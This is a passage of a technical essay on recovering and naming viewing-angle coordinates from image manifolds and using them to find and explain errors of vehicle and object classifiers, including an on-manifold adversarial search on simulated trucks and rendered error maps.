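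In the band from before, suppose that azimuth and elevation also change the picture in perpendicular directions, and let the dictionary contain azimuth a, elevation e and the mixture (a + e)/√2. Any two of these are valid coordinates. Reproducing the identity matrix with a and e takes coefficients of total size 2 at each point, while a and the mixture need 2.83, because the coefficients must be larger to undo their overlap. The penalty therefore selects azimuth and elevation. But if we add (a − e)/√2 to the dictionary, the two mixtures together also need only 2, so they tie with azimuth and elevation. The penalty is lower for coordinates with perpendicular gradients, and the user has to make sure that every entry in the dictionary is meaningful.

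Zhang and colleagues prove that TSLasso finds the right functions under several conditions. The manifold must be compact and free of extreme bends, the pictures must lie on it without noise, and their density must stay between two positive bounds. No dictionary function may have a zero gradient anywhere on the manifold. The right set must be the only set of d functions whose gradients span the tangent space almost everywhere, which rules out the three-function example. The gradients in the set must also point in directions different enough from one another and from those of the gradients outside it. For a suitable λ, and once n exceeds a threshold that depends on the manifold, TSLasso then selects the right set with probability at least 1 − 4n^(−2/d), or 1 − 4/n for two angles. The theorem does not give a value for the threshold.

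Their main test uses molecules. Toluene has 15 atoms, and chemists already knew that its shape depends mostly on one torsion, the twist of its methyl group about the bond that attaches it. Zhang and colleagues took 50,000 simulated configurations and a dictionary of 30 torsions, and ran the regression at 100 random points. TSLasso selected one of the six torsions about that bond in all 25 repetitions. It also selected one torsion for each of the two relevant bonds in all 25 repetitions for ethanol, whose configurations form a two-dimensional surface, and in 24 of 25 for malonaldehyde.

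The six toluene torsions measure the same twist from different atoms, much as one can measure azimuth from a truck's nose or its tail. The regression doesn't determine which torsion to use. Meila and colleagues note more generally that the selection may not be unique if one function is a smooth monotonic function of another. A dictionary can therefore identify the factor without determining its zero point or scale.

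Azimuth is harder to include in such a dictionary. TSLasso needs each function's gradient with respect to the data, and a torsion has one because it is a formula in the positions of atoms. Nobody has a comparable formula for computing a truck's azimuth from the pixels of its picture. A substitute such as the width of the outline has a formula, but most widths correspond to four or more azimuths, because a box of length l and width w, seen from far away at ground level and at azimuth a, has an outline of width w|cos a| + l|sin a|. TSLasso could still select the outline width, because its criterion is local and the width changes with azimuth almost everywhere.

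The extended label from the previous method is a better candidate. The Nyström formula is a smooth function of the pixel values, so the extended cosine and sine of azimuth have gradients, as does a network trained to predict them. Both the extension and the network require known angles, so the dictionary is no longer used to name the coordinates. It can still be used to test whether the two viewing angles account for the manifold when functions for the sun's height or the distance are included as alternatives.

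### Training on pictures with their poses

*Learning Pose Image Manifolds Using Geometry-Preserving GANs and Elasticae* (Liang, Turaga and Srivastava, 2023) and its follow-up, *Learning Geometry of Pose Image Manifolds in Latent Spaces Using Geometry-Preserving GANs* (Liang, Beaudett and colleagues, 2025), start from images paired with the rotations that produced them. Their pose manifold contains the images of one object under all rotations in space. It has three dimensions because it includes roll as well as azimuth and elevation.

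In the 2025 version, an encoder network reduces a 128 by 128 pixel picture to five numbers, and a generator network turns them back into a picture. The recorded rotations determine which pictures count as neighbours. Dividing the difference between two neighbouring pictures by the angle between their rotations gives an approximate tangent vector, and the vectors from 16 neighbours together give the tangent space. Training penalises the encoder for distorting the distances between pictures or the differences in direction between tangent spaces.

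The researchers evaluated the result by interpolating between views. They picked two views, joined their codes by a curve that follows the tangent directions at both ends, and compared the pictures generated along the curve with true renderings. For a chair, the average total squared error over 100 such paths was 436, against 1,639 for the same kind of network without the geometric terms and with straight lines between codes. A straight line between distant views could leave the manifold, and the generated picture then no longer showed an intact chair. According to the 2023 paper, almost any interpolation works between views about 5 degrees apart, but interpolating between views 30 to 40 degrees apart requires using the manifold's geometry.

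The five coordinates have no names, but every training picture has a rotation attached, so one can estimate a new picture's pose from the rotations of its neighbours in the five-dimensional space. The published errors are in pixel values rather than degrees, so they don't show how accurate an estimate of azimuth would be. The experiments also cover only a patch of 36 by 72 by 72 degrees in the three rotation coordinates, which is about 1% of all rotations and includes no full turn.

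A network can also output the viewpoint directly. In *CNNs based Viewpoint Estimation for Volume Visualization*, Shi and Tao (2018) rendered scanned objects such as heads from known directions and trained a separate network for each category to estimate the direction. Because the training directions are known, the outputs can be called azimuth and elevation from the start. However, the network does not provide tangent directions or a way to return a point to the manifold, and an attack that must stay on the manifold needs both. The extended label is more convenient for such an attack because its value and gradient are available at every step.

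### Why pictures alone cannot settle the names

In all these methods, the names come from a person or from a renderer's records. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that some such outside information is necessary. A representation is disentangled if each coordinate follows a single true factor. When there are two or more statistically independent factors, no method can find such a representation from pictures alone, however many pictures it has, without further assumptions.

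The proof remixes the factors. Suppose the camera's azimuth a is evenly distributed over the full turn and independent of its elevation e. Define a new coordinate

a′ = a + 2e (modulo 360)

This coordinate is also evenly distributed and independent of e. A second renderer that takes a′ and e as inputs, and internally sets the azimuth to a′ − 2e, produces exactly the same pictures with the same frequencies. In this renderer, raising e by 10 degrees while holding a′ fixed also swings the camera 20 degrees around the object. No one can tell from the pictures alone which renderer made them, so a method that recovers a and e is correct only if the first renderer made them.

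This example mixes only one of the coordinates. The theorem uses remixings in which changing one original factor changes every new coordinate, as Locatello (2021) explains in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*. For example, if two independent factors have the same normal distribution, rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, proportional to the factors' sum and difference, that are also independent and normally distributed. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer treatment of the theorem, notes that the proof covers only independent factors, though a similar result probably holds for dependent ones.

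Isomap and the graph Laplacian add an assumption that the theorem does not make, that pixel distance reflects the factors. This explains how the axes of Tenenbaum's face maps could closely match azimuth and elevation without any labels. On the idealised band, lines of constant a′ run at a slant, and the slow eigenfunctions depend on a rather than a′. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) allows that real data sets may have structure that favours the true factors, whereas the theorem covers arbitrary ones.

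The assumption can fail for pictures of vehicles, because azimuth and elevation need not change a truck's picture in perpendicular directions. Even on the idealised band, the slowest-varying function of elevation has the same eigenvalue as cos 4a and sin 4a, so the computation may return any mixture of the three. A plot of such a mixture would show elevation with a ripple that repeats four times over a full turn of azimuth.

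The *Commentary* concludes that disentanglement needs explicit labels, implicit supervision or assumptions about the data and the method. Weak labels can be enough for elevation. Suppose we know which pictures were taken from the same camera height, as we would for turntable photographs, but don't know any of the angles. A coordinate that stays constant within each group can depend only on elevation, so it can't mix elevation with azimuth. Its scale is still unknown, but a few measured angles would determine it.

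### A full turn, a symmetric object and a view from overhead

Even with perfect labels, azimuth is awkward to average because it wraps around at 360 degrees. The average of 359 and 1 is 180, the opposite side of the object. This affects label extension, which relies on weighted averages. On the unit circle with bandwidth ε = 0.5, the plain weighted average of the azimuths around a picture at 10 degrees is about 143 degrees, because more than a third of the weight falls on pictures with azimuths just below 360.

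Coding each azimuth as its cosine and sine removes the problem. The cosines of 359 and 1 degrees are both 0.9998 and their sines are −0.0175 and 0.0175, so the averages are 0.9998 and 0, and the two-argument arctangent returns 0 degrees. For the picture at 10 degrees, averaging shrinks both numbers by the same factor, so the arctangent still returns 10. This coding also needs fewer eigenfunctions. On an evenly sampled ring, the cosine and sine are each a single eigenfunction, while the azimuth in degrees requires infinitely many because it jumps from 360 to 0.

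Symmetric objects cause a different failure. A box van with identical front and rear gives the same picture at a and at a + 180, so a full turn of the camera runs through the loop of pictures twice. The slowest-varying functions on the loop are cos 2a and sin 2a. If we use cos a and sin a as labels, each picture receives two opposite pairs of values, which average to zero and leave the arctangent undefined. The labels cos 2a and sin 2a work, but they give azimuth only modulo 180, and an explanation that uses this coordinate can't distinguish failures at the front from failures at the rear. Liang and colleagues exclude such objects by assumption.

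A real van is only nearly symmetric. If its front and rear views differ by less than the bandwidth, the kernel treats them as neighbours, and the recovered surface joins two viewpoints half a turn apart. A network that outputs a single angle cannot show this ambiguity. Shi and Tao therefore divided the sphere of viewing directions into equal regions and trained their network to output a probability for each, so that two symmetric viewpoints can both receive a high probability.

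They also object to treating azimuth and elevation as uniform units, and measure errors by the distance δ along the viewing sphere:

cos δ = sin e₁ sin e₂ + cos e₁ cos e₂ cos(a₁ − a₂)

An azimuth error of 30 degrees corresponds to 30 degrees of camera travel for a level view, but only about 5 degrees at an elevation of 80 degrees. Directly overhead, it corresponds to no travel, because every azimuth describes the same camera position. If the renderer uses the azimuth to set which way is up in the picture, changing the azimuth still rotates the overhead picture, but this rotation is roll. Azimuth has no meaning for an overhead photograph whose rotation is arbitrary.

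### What coordinates from flows require

In *Discovering Data Manifold Geometry through Geometric Properties*, Vigouroux, Drumetz and colleagues (2026) build some of these constraints into the learning. They represent each coordinate by a flow, a rule that moves every data point continuously along the manifold. Applying any two flows must give the same result in either order. Each flow must change its own coordinate at a constant rate and leave the others unchanged, and following all the flows for the right times must bring every point to the same reference point. They also forbid flows that squeeze neighbouring points together, since a flow could otherwise reach the reference point by collapsing the data.

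These requirements make a set of coordinates consistent, but they don't identify azimuth. On a flat patch, the pair (a′, e) satisfies them just as the pair (a, e) does, because the flows of both pairs move all points in parallel at constant speed.

The theory also requires the manifold to be compact and connected, and a single smooth, invertible map must take all of it to a region of ordinary space with the same number of dimensions. A ring of views at constant elevation fails because no such map takes a closed loop to a line. A band of views spanning a range of elevations can be flattened into a disc with a hole, but the coordinates are then horizontal and vertical position in the plane, and some of the routes to the reference point would cross the hole. Getting azimuth and elevation as the coordinates requires cutting the band.

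The full sphere of viewing directions has no such map either. When Vigouroux and colleagues applied the method to a sphere, the learned directions were good over most of the surface but degenerated near the poles. For future work, they propose joining several local coordinate systems. Two overlapping systems would be enough for a band, for instance one covering azimuths from 0° to 200° and another from 180° to 380°.

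Their experiments use synthetic surfaces of known shape, not pictures, but one comparison matters for viewing angles. On a rolled-up sheet, an ordinary autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs them, found the tangent planes to within 0.03 degrees on average. However, its coordinates did not keep a constant rate, and their average error was 0.91 on a measure where 0 is perfect. A coordinate can thus be accurate in every small neighbourhood while one unit represents different amounts in different places.

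### Checks on a named coordinate

The most direct check of a recovered coordinate is its error in degrees on views held out of training. Azimuth error is measured the shorter way around the circle, so 359° and 1° differ by 2°. The held-out views should form whole sectors, perhaps 30° wide, because with images at every degree, a randomly chosen test view has neighbours one degree away on both sides, and nearly any method will interpolate between them.

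Correlation is a poor substitute for error in degrees because it depends on the range of angles covered. Tenenbaum's correlations were 0.99 for azimuth and 0.95 for elevation, but his azimuths covered 180 degrees and his elevations only 20. If the views were evenly spread, a straight-line fit would leave a typical error of about 7 degrees in azimuth and 2 in elevation, so elevation would have the smaller error despite its lower correlation. An average error can also mislead. An average of 9 degrees may mean that every view is off by 9 degrees, or that 5% of the views have front and rear exchanged and the rest are perfect. The full distribution of errors distinguishes these two cases.

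The coordinate should also be monotonic. As the camera rises at fixed azimuth, the recovered elevation should rise without ever falling, and as the camera circles the object once, the recovered azimuth should go around exactly once in one direction. If a coordinate passes this check but its scale is uneven, for example because the views were sampled unevenly, it can still support the claim that a classifier fails on steeper views, but it has to be calibrated against known angles before it can support a claim about a specific angle, such as 35 degrees.

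Finally, the coordinate should not respond to any other factor. To test recovered elevation, one holds the true elevation fixed, varies azimuth, light and paint in turn, and records how far the recovered value drifts. Accuracy on a convenient test set is not enough. The remixed coordinate a′ equals azimuth exactly on level views but is off by 20 degrees at an elevation of 10 degrees, so a test set of level views would miss the error. This check is difficult with everyday photographs because the factors tend to vary together. If most pictures from above also show the front of the car, a coordinate fitted to them may respond partly to azimuth and still predict elevation well on similar photographs. A renderer can vary one factor at a time, which makes the drift measurable.

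## A worked demonstration on simulated vehicles

Mahler and colleagues combined these tools in one search and tested it on two vehicle classifiers. The search starts from a correctly labelled picture, follows the classifier's loss along the class manifold until the label changes, and returns the azimuth and elevation of the mislabelled picture. The preprint appeared in August 2023 and the journal version in February 2024.

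The work was part of Geometries of Learning, a programme of the American military research agency DARPA. In its call for proposals, DARPA (2022) hypothesized that the images of an object form a manifold, and expected that understanding this geometry better would help train networks. It capped each award at $1 million, covering both a feasibility study and a proof of concept. The Center for Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence's *Antil & Berry studying Geometries Of Learning (GoL)* lists $1 million in total funding for this project, from April 2022 to August 2023.

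Adversarial training, which adds a network's own adversarial examples to its training pictures, makes the network harder to attack but often less accurate on ordinary pictures. Mahler and colleagues suspected that accuracy drops because the added pictures have left the manifold of their class, and earlier work with autoencoders supported this view. Besides explaining errors, they therefore wanted pictures that fool the classifier but still show a proper truck.

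### The pictures

The pictures come from AirSim, a Microsoft simulation platform, and show seven types of vehicle: a pickup truck, an SUV, a sedan, a dump truck, a box truck, a jeep and a forklift. For each type, the simulated camera captured views at every combination of whole-degree azimuth from 1 to 360 and elevation from 1 to 45, which makes 16,200 views. The vehicles appear in six types of scene, urban and rural. The researchers reduced the pictures from 256 by 256 pixels to 128 by 128, so each one is a list of 49,152 numbers.

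They also had a segmentation map for each picture, marking the pixels that belong to the vehicle, so they could cut the vehicle out and place it on a flat colour or a randomly chosen scene. If the background changed at random from picture to picture, it would add its own variation, and the views of one vehicle would no longer form a two-dimensional surface.

The one-degree spacing helps the manifold estimate, which needs close neighbours. It also reduces classifier errors, because a network that has trained on a truck from every degree of azimuth makes few mistakes within the trained range. Most of the errors in this study therefore lie outside that range.

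### The search, step by step

The search needs a starting picture x₀ with its correct label, a step size α, and two tangent vectors v₁ and v₂ at x₀. It then repeats the following:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixel values of the current picture x.
2. Keep only the part of g that lies in the tangent plane, Pg = (v₁·g)v₁ + (v₂·g)v₂.
3. Move the picture to x + αPg.
4. Bring the result back to the manifold with the Nyström projection.
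5. Read off the azimuth and elevation of the projected picture by extending the known angles of the training pictures.
6. Classify the projected picture. If the label is still correct, return to the first step.

Steps 1 to 4 make up the update

xₜ₊₁ = π( xₜ + α P∇L(xₜ) )

This search can turn the truck by any amount, because a truck seen from another side is still a truck. Ordinary projected gradient descent keeps the image within a small ball around the original.

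The tangent vectors are the first two fields of the spectral exterior calculus, evaluated at the starting picture. Because those fields are perpendicular only on average over the manifold, Mahler and colleagues first convert them into two perpendicular unit vectors. They use the same plane throughout the search because computing a new one at every step made little difference to the result after the Nyström projection.

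This is surprising at first, because the tangent of a sharp picture is accurate only over a short range. One possible explanation is that fields built from slow eigenfunctions describe a blurred version of the pictures, whose tangent plane turns more slowly. Another is that the Nyström projection corrects most of the error in direction.

We can work out what one step does to the angles. Suppose the derivatives of the picture in azimuth and elevation are perpendicular and span the tangent plane. To first order, a step changes the elevation by

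Δe = α (∂L/∂e) / ‖∂R/∂e‖²

and the azimuth by the same formula with a in place of e. The numerator is the slope of the loss on the error map. The search therefore climbs the map uphill, although nobody has to draw the map first. It moves further where the loss rises steeply, and less far where one degree changes many pixels.

This kind of search can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss where the correct label still has the highest score. Every direction along the manifold then lowers the loss, so the label never changes. The published pseudo-code stops only when the label changes, so in practice it needs a step limit. A search that finds no error also doesn't prove that none exists.

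Mahler and colleagues illustrate two searches, each on a small patch of views instead of the full band:

| | Pickup truck | Luxury SUV |
|---|---|---|
| Network | VGG11 | Two convolutional layers |
| Elevations in the network's training | 10° to 30° | 20° to 30° |
| Elevations in the patch | 0° to 40° | 20° to 30° |
| Azimuths in the patch | 80° to 120° | 135° to 165° |
| Views in the patch at one-degree steps | about 1,640 | 341 |
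| Starting elevation and azimuth | 30°, 100° | 20°, 150° |
| Step size α | 10^6.38, or 2.4 million | 10^5.23, or 170,000 |

A patch has no 360-degree seam, so azimuth can serve as a single number without the cosine and sine.

### A pickup seen from too far above

VGG11 is a standard image network with eleven layers of adjustable weights. The researchers trained it on all azimuths but only on elevations from 10 to 30 degrees, then mapped its loss and predicted labels for the pickup over all available views. For the search, they chose a training picture close to a decision boundary, at 100 degrees of azimuth and 30 degrees of elevation, the upper edge of the trained range.

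At step 5 the network no longer labelled the picture as a pickup. The recovered angles were 39.36 degrees of elevation and 101.22 degrees of azimuth, and the error map, which uses ordinary simulated views, shows wrong labels in that region. Elevation had increased by 9.36 degrees and azimuth by only 1.22, so the direction of steepest increase in the loss was almost entirely toward higher elevation.

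Near an azimuth of 100 degrees, the classifier recognises this pickup when the camera looks down at 30 degrees, but no longer does by about 39 degrees. The training images included no views above 30 degrees. An engineer can add steeper views to the training set or keep the camera below 30 degrees.

The search locates the angle at which recognition fails only to within the gap between the last correctly labelled picture and the first mislabelled one, which can be wide. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the score of the correct label. This factor is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.5 when p is 0.5. With α fixed and everything else equal, a step near the boundary can therefore be fifty times as long as one taken where the classifier is confident, and the last step may go well past the boundary.

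The 45 pictures at azimuth 100 on the error map would be enough to determine the threshold for that azimuth. A single search finds only one mislabelled view and a route to it.

The reading of 39.36 degrees may also be a little below the true elevation, because it is less than a degree from the top of the patch, where the extended label tends to be too low. In the idealised cosine expansion for a patch from 0 to 40 degrees, a picture taken at 40 degrees gets a reading of 36.2 degrees with one cosine and 38.0 with two. This doesn't change the plain-language explanation when the region of errors is broad, but it would matter if the region were only two degrees wide.

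The projection probably did not cause the mistake, although it can blur a picture. Every earlier picture in the search had also been through the projection and was still classified correctly, since the search would otherwise have ended sooner. The error map, which does not use the projection, also has errors in the same place.

### An SUV with a reflection on its side

The pickup result is easy to explain because networks often do badly on views outside their training range. In the second, harder experiment, Mahler and colleagues looked for an error inside the trained range and gave the geometry tools only pictures from that range.

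The second network is very small. It has two convolutional layers, with 12 and 24 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, and a final layer that turns 24,576 numbers into a score for each vehicle type. With seven types, the network has about 175,000 adjustable numbers. The researchers placed the vehicles on random backgrounds during training so that the network could not use the background to tell them apart. After six ordinary passes through the training pictures, they switched to adversarial training and continued until they had completed 100 passes.

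On the error map for the luxury SUV, most errors lay outside the training elevations of 20 to 30 degrees. Within that range, the network misclassified a few scattered views as a box truck or a sedan. The search began at 20 degrees of elevation and 150 degrees of azimuth and ended at an image that the network classified as a box truck.

The researchers noticed that the mislabelled ones among such pictures often had a reflection on the side of the vehicle. They also found this pattern in the training data, where reflections were rare and the network commonly mistook a luxury SUV with a reflection for a white box truck. The reflections were an unexpected by-product of AirSim's lighting and scenery.

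This discovery is more useful than the first. Scattered errors on a map look like noise, and people may well ignore them. Here the search found a specific mislabelled picture inside the trained range, and examining it gave the researchers an idea they could check against the data. Anyone who wants to repair the classifier now knows to vary the reflections.

But azimuth and elevation played only a small part in that explanation. In terms of viewing angle, the network calls the SUV a box truck from certain directions. This is true of the simulated scene because the vehicle and surroundings are fixed, so the viewing direction determines whether a reflection is visible. However, this description is misleading about the cause, and it would stop being true if the light changed.

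A side window that leans inwards, so that its glass faces 25 degrees above the horizontal, acts as a mirror. A camera directly opposite it, at an elevation of 20 degrees, records the reflection of whatever lies 30 degrees above the horizon, because the two lines of sight make equal angles with the direction the glass faces. If the sun is at 30 degrees, the window therefore flashes at a camera elevation of 20 degrees. Raising the sun to 40 degrees moves the flash to a camera elevation of 10 degrees. An error that moves with the flash would then appear at a different place on the error map, and a rule that the classifier fails at 20 degrees would be wrong.

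A third coordinate for the direction of the light would express this properly, but it requires pictures in which the light varies, because the coordinates can only describe factors that someone varied when making the data. Here, people had to look at the pictures to come up with the word "reflection".

The evidence that the reflection causes the error is also incomplete. Mahler and colleagues give no rates for "often" and "commonly", so we can't compare the error rate with and without a reflection. Even that comparison wouldn't establish the cause. Under fixed light, the reflection appears only from particular viewing directions, so something else visible from those directions, such as a large flat side, could be responsible. We could separate these explanations by painting out the reflection and classifying the picture again, or by moving the light while the camera stays where it is.

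### Why the steps are so large

The step size of 2.4 million is large, given that ordinary attacks change pixel values by small amounts, partly because the gradient was not scaled to a standard length. Mahler and colleagues report that its length was typically about 10⁻³ and point out that scaling it would allow a smaller α. With a gradient of length 1, the step size for the pickup would be about 2,400.

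A step of 2,400 along the full gradient would still go far beyond any valid picture, because two pictures of this size are at most 222 apart (the square root of 49,152) when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The search works because it first removes the part of the gradient outside the tangent plane, which leaves a vector several orders of magnitude shorter. If the gradient shrinks by a factor of 1,000, for example, the step has a length of 2.4.

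So almost all of the gradient points away from the manifold. This is partly due to the number of dimensions. The tangent plane has two of the image space's 49,152 dimensions, so a random direction projected onto it would keep on average about 1/157 of its length (the square root of 2/49,152). A reduction by a factor of 1,000 or more would mean that the loss is even less sensitive to the camera angle than to an average direction in image space.

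Training may explain this. The network was trained on images of the pickup from every azimuth and 21 elevations, so it learned to keep its score high as the camera moved among those views. Nothing in ordinary training requires the score to stay high when the pixels change in ways that no camera could produce.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Its method starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise a network's score for one class until the score passes a set threshold. Repeating this samples the set of images that the network confidently places in the class. Even a lower estimate of that set's dimension far exceeds the dimension of the class's natural images. There are thus many ways that following a network's gradient can lead to images that are nothing like photographs.

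The share of the gradient that lies on the manifold is easy to measure. *Persistent Classification* (2024) divides the gradient's length by the length of its projection onto directions taken from the data. A ratio of 1 means that the gradient lies entirely along those directions, and a ratio of 1,000 means that the projection accounts for a millionth of the gradient's squared length. Mahler and colleagues say only that the reduction is several orders of magnitude and is visible in their illustrations. Computing the ratio for every picture in the patch would show whether the two angles account for a larger share of the gradient near the classifier's errors than elsewhere.

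The step size was 14 times smaller for the SUV than for the pickup. One possible reason is that the second network was adversarially trained. According to *On the Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples*, earlier research found that such training aligns a network's gradients with a small number of main variations in the data. Camera angle is a main variation here, so more of the gradient may have stayed in the tangent plane. But the two experiments also differ in the network, the vehicle, the starting view and the backgrounds, and nobody has tested these separately.

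The published step sizes are also slightly inconsistent. For the pickup, the text gives α as 10^6.38, but the caption to the illustrated search shows the projected gradient multiplied by 10^7, about four times as much. Readers can't tell for certain which value produced the error at 39.36 degrees.

### What two searches can establish

The study shows that the whole procedure can work in at least one case. The geometry tools moved a picture of a truck along its manifold, a real network changed the label it gave the picture, and the recovered angles led to a place where the error map also has errors. The method could have failed at several points along the way.

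The demonstration doesn't measure how often the method succeeds. Mahler and colleagues started the pickup search next to a known decision boundary. They then tried a range of step sizes to find the smallest that produced an error, which is reasonable for a demonstration but guarantees an example if one is within reach. To measure a success rate, they would need to fix the step size beforehand, start from many correctly labelled views, and count how many searches reach an error. This would be a modest amount of work, since the SUV patch has only 341 views.

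They report no error for the recovered angles either. The two decimals in 39.36 are finer than the one-degree spacing of the data, and agreement with a region on the error map doesn't test that precision. One could test it by leaving out a block of known views and comparing their recovered angles with the true ones. One could also easily render the pickup at exactly 39.36 and 101.22 degrees and compare the picture with the one from the search.

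The shape of the SUV patch raises a further doubt. Tangent fields built from slow eigenfunctions can't point across the edge of a patch, so they shrink to zero as they approach it. Suppose a one-degree change in azimuth alters the image as much as a one-degree change in elevation. On a patch 30 degrees wide and 10 degrees high, the two smoothest fields would both run along azimuth. The second would have four times the energy of the first, and the smoothest field along elevation would have nine times as much, so taking only the first two fields would leave out elevation. The pickup's patch is square, which avoids this problem. Mahler and colleagues plotted the pickup's fields and confirmed by eye that they followed the manifold, but they show no such plot for the SUV.

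More fundamentally, it is unclear what the search adds to an error map. The search needs a dense set of pictures with recorded angles to learn the manifold. Running all 341 or 1,640 of those pictures through the classifier takes very little time and maps every error in the patch at one-degree resolution. The map also gives the threshold and the shape of the mislabelled region, which the search does not.

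Mahler and colleagues hope to use recovered coordinates to explain decision boundaries without sampling every possible input. Their experiments don't test this, because the sampling was already complete. The search could have an advantage for errors that fall between the sampled views, or for collections in which only a few pictures have known angles.

The researchers acknowledge another limitation of the pickup error. The geometry tools used pictures from elevations that the network had not trained on, so the resulting adversarial picture would not be a fair addition to the training set. The SUV experiment does not have this problem. The researchers did not retrain a network on the pictures from the search in either case, so the study contains no evidence that on-manifold examples of this kind improve robustness or preserve accuracy.

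The researchers also caution that pictures of one class taken outside a simulator typically don't have continuously varying parameters, and that the tools need more work before they can handle such data. A collection of pickup photographs contains many different trucks, each seen from a few directions with large gaps between them. The simulator's one-degree grid avoids this problem.

### Replications and related work since 2024

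As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or direct extension of the vehicle study. An exact replication would need the original pictures, which Mahler and colleagues withhold because of commercial restrictions. They describe how they made the data so that others can produce similar data, but they don't give the bandwidth, number of neighbours or number of eigenfunctions they used for the vehicles, each of which affects the recovered angles.

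*Gradient Descent on Point Clouds and Applications in Learned Operator Correction* (2026) studies the same two moves used in such searches, a step along the part of the gradient in the tangent space and then a correction back towards the manifold. It proves that, for a known manifold, these steps converge to a continuous descent along the manifold if, among other conditions, the gradient is bounded, the tangent directions change gradually near the manifold, and the pull back towards it is strong enough.

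This supports the general design of the vehicle search but doesn't cover the search itself. The theorem assumes that the tangent space is recomputed at every step, while Mahler and colleagues use the first one throughout. Their pickup also moved by roughly two degrees of elevation per step, which is far from continuous, and they had to estimate the manifold from pictures.

*MOO* (2026) studies the effects of viewing angle without recovering the angles from a manifold. It is a dataset for recognising individual cattle, with animals rendered at 16 azimuths and 8 elevations and small random shifts around each. To isolate elevation, it compares groups of images that each have one elevation and all the azimuths, and it does the reverse to isolate azimuth. This gives the average effect of each angle, but an error confined to one combination of the two, as a reflection can be, would largely disappear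 in those averages.

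## Experiments that render an object from every angle

With a 3D model of the object, the experimenter can set azimuth and elevation, render the picture and classify it, so there is no need to recover the angles or debate what to call them. The main experiments of this kind date from 2018 to 2021, and most of the networks they tested are older, including AlexNet (2012), VGG (2014), ResNet (2015) and Inception-v3 (2015). Their error rates don't describe current models, but the experimental designs are still the most direct way to find out whether a viewing angle causes an error.

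### Maps of 100 shapes

After the teapot, Hamdi and Ghanem mapped 100 shapes in ten classes from ShapeNet, a public library of 3D models. They varied azimuth over the full turn and elevation from −10 degrees, slightly below the object, to 90 degrees. Steps of about three degrees gave about 4,000 pictures per shape. AlexNet, VGG-11, ResNet50 and InceptionV3 each classified every picture, for a total of 1.6 million evaluations. All four were trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.

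Hamdi and Ghanem call these error maps network semantic maps. InceptionV3's maps have wide areas of almost full confidence, with pockets where the score drops sharply. A chair's map has more of these pockets than a cup's. Hamdi and Ghanem call the pockets traps because they are hard to find without the map. A pocket nine degrees wide and nine degrees high covers about 0.2% of the map, so 100 random test views would have only a one in five chance of hitting it.

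A flat map of azimuth and elevation exaggerates the area of steep views, because circles of constant elevation shrink towards the top of the sphere of camera positions. Elevations above 60 degrees fill 30% of this map but only 11% of the area it covers on the sphere. An average over the map therefore gives these views more than twice their proper weight. Multiplying each cell by the cosine of its elevation corrects this.

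### Growing a box instead of filling a grid

A grid is practical for two angles but not for many factors. Hamdi and Ghanem used 180 azimuths, one every two degrees, to plot the teapot's score around a full turn. Eight factors at that resolution would require 180⁸ pictures, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁸, which would take 35 million years at a thousand pictures a second.

Their alternative starts from one viewpoint and grows a region around it for as long as the classifier remains confident. With azimuth alone, the region is an interval from p to q. The simplest version adjusts both ends to minimise

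L(p, q) = −∫ₚ^q f(u) du + (λ/2)(q − p)²

The first term rewards including high scores, and the second penalises width so that the interval can't grow without limit. Gradient descent moves the right end outwards at a rate proportional to f(q) − λ(q − p), and the left end in the same way. Growth stops when the two terms in this rate are equal. Since f is at most 1, the interval can't become wider than 1/λ, even if the classifier is right all the way round. This probably explains why the simple version tended to find regions that were too small.

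The second version replaces the penalty with a comparison. It adds a narrow strip on either side of the interval, ending at P on the left and Q on the right, and minimises the area under f in the strips minus the area under f in the interval. The right end then moves outwards at a rate proportional to

2f(q) − (1 + α/2) f(Q) − (α/2) f(P)

where α is the combined width of the strips relative to the interval, set at 0.05. If all the scores are 1, the rate is 0.95. If they are all 0.1, it is 0.095. The boundary thus slows down as the score falls instead of stopping at a fixed threshold. A third version also uses the slope of f at the ends, which requires gradients through both the network and the renderer.

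With two angles the interval becomes a rectangle, and with n factors it becomes a box with 2ⁿ corners. The method estimates the area under f using only the scores at the corners. This keeps computation down, but the method can overlook a small region of failure in the middle of the box if no corner passes through it, so it may miss the traps that Hamdi and Ghanem warn about.

For two angles, the box doesn't save any evaluations either. The second version needs eight evaluations per step, so the published 800 steps take 6,400 evaluations from a single starting view, more than the whole map. The box does save evaluations when there are more factors. With eight factors, it needs 512 evaluations per step, or about 410,000 in total, compared with 10¹⁸ for the whole map.

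To compare networks, Hamdi and Ghanem grew boxes from four fixed starting views for each shape and averaged their sizes over the three versions. They then divided by the size of the whole map:

| Network | Average robust region, share of the map | Error rate on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| InceptionV3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

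ResNet50's robust region corresponds to a rectangle of about 120 degrees of azimuth by 50 degrees of elevation, and InceptionV3's to about 57 by 50. InceptionV3 is the most accurate of the four classifiers on photographs but has the smallest robust region, so accuracy on a standard test set is a poor guide to how well a classifier handles changes in viewing angle.

ResNet50's lead is less certain, because Hamdi and Ghanem used a ResNet's average score, and no other network's, to decide which shapes to include. The collection may therefore favour ResNet50. Repeating the selection with InceptionV3's scores would show how much of the gap remains. Hamdi and Ghanem also warn against treating the shares as absolute values, which would ignore their dependence on the chosen shapes and range of angles.

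### Changing the angle and nothing else

Rendering lets researchers change the viewing angle while holding everything else in the scene fixed, which is rarely possible with ordinary photographs. If a classifier labels the original picture correctly but gives the new one a different label, the change of angle caused the error.

Alcorn and colleagues ran this test in 2018 on Inception-v3, using 30 purchased 3D models of vehicles and street objects such as traffic lights. To check that poor rendering was not causing the errors, they first tested the network on 36 ordinary views of each object. It classified 83% of these correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet photographs.

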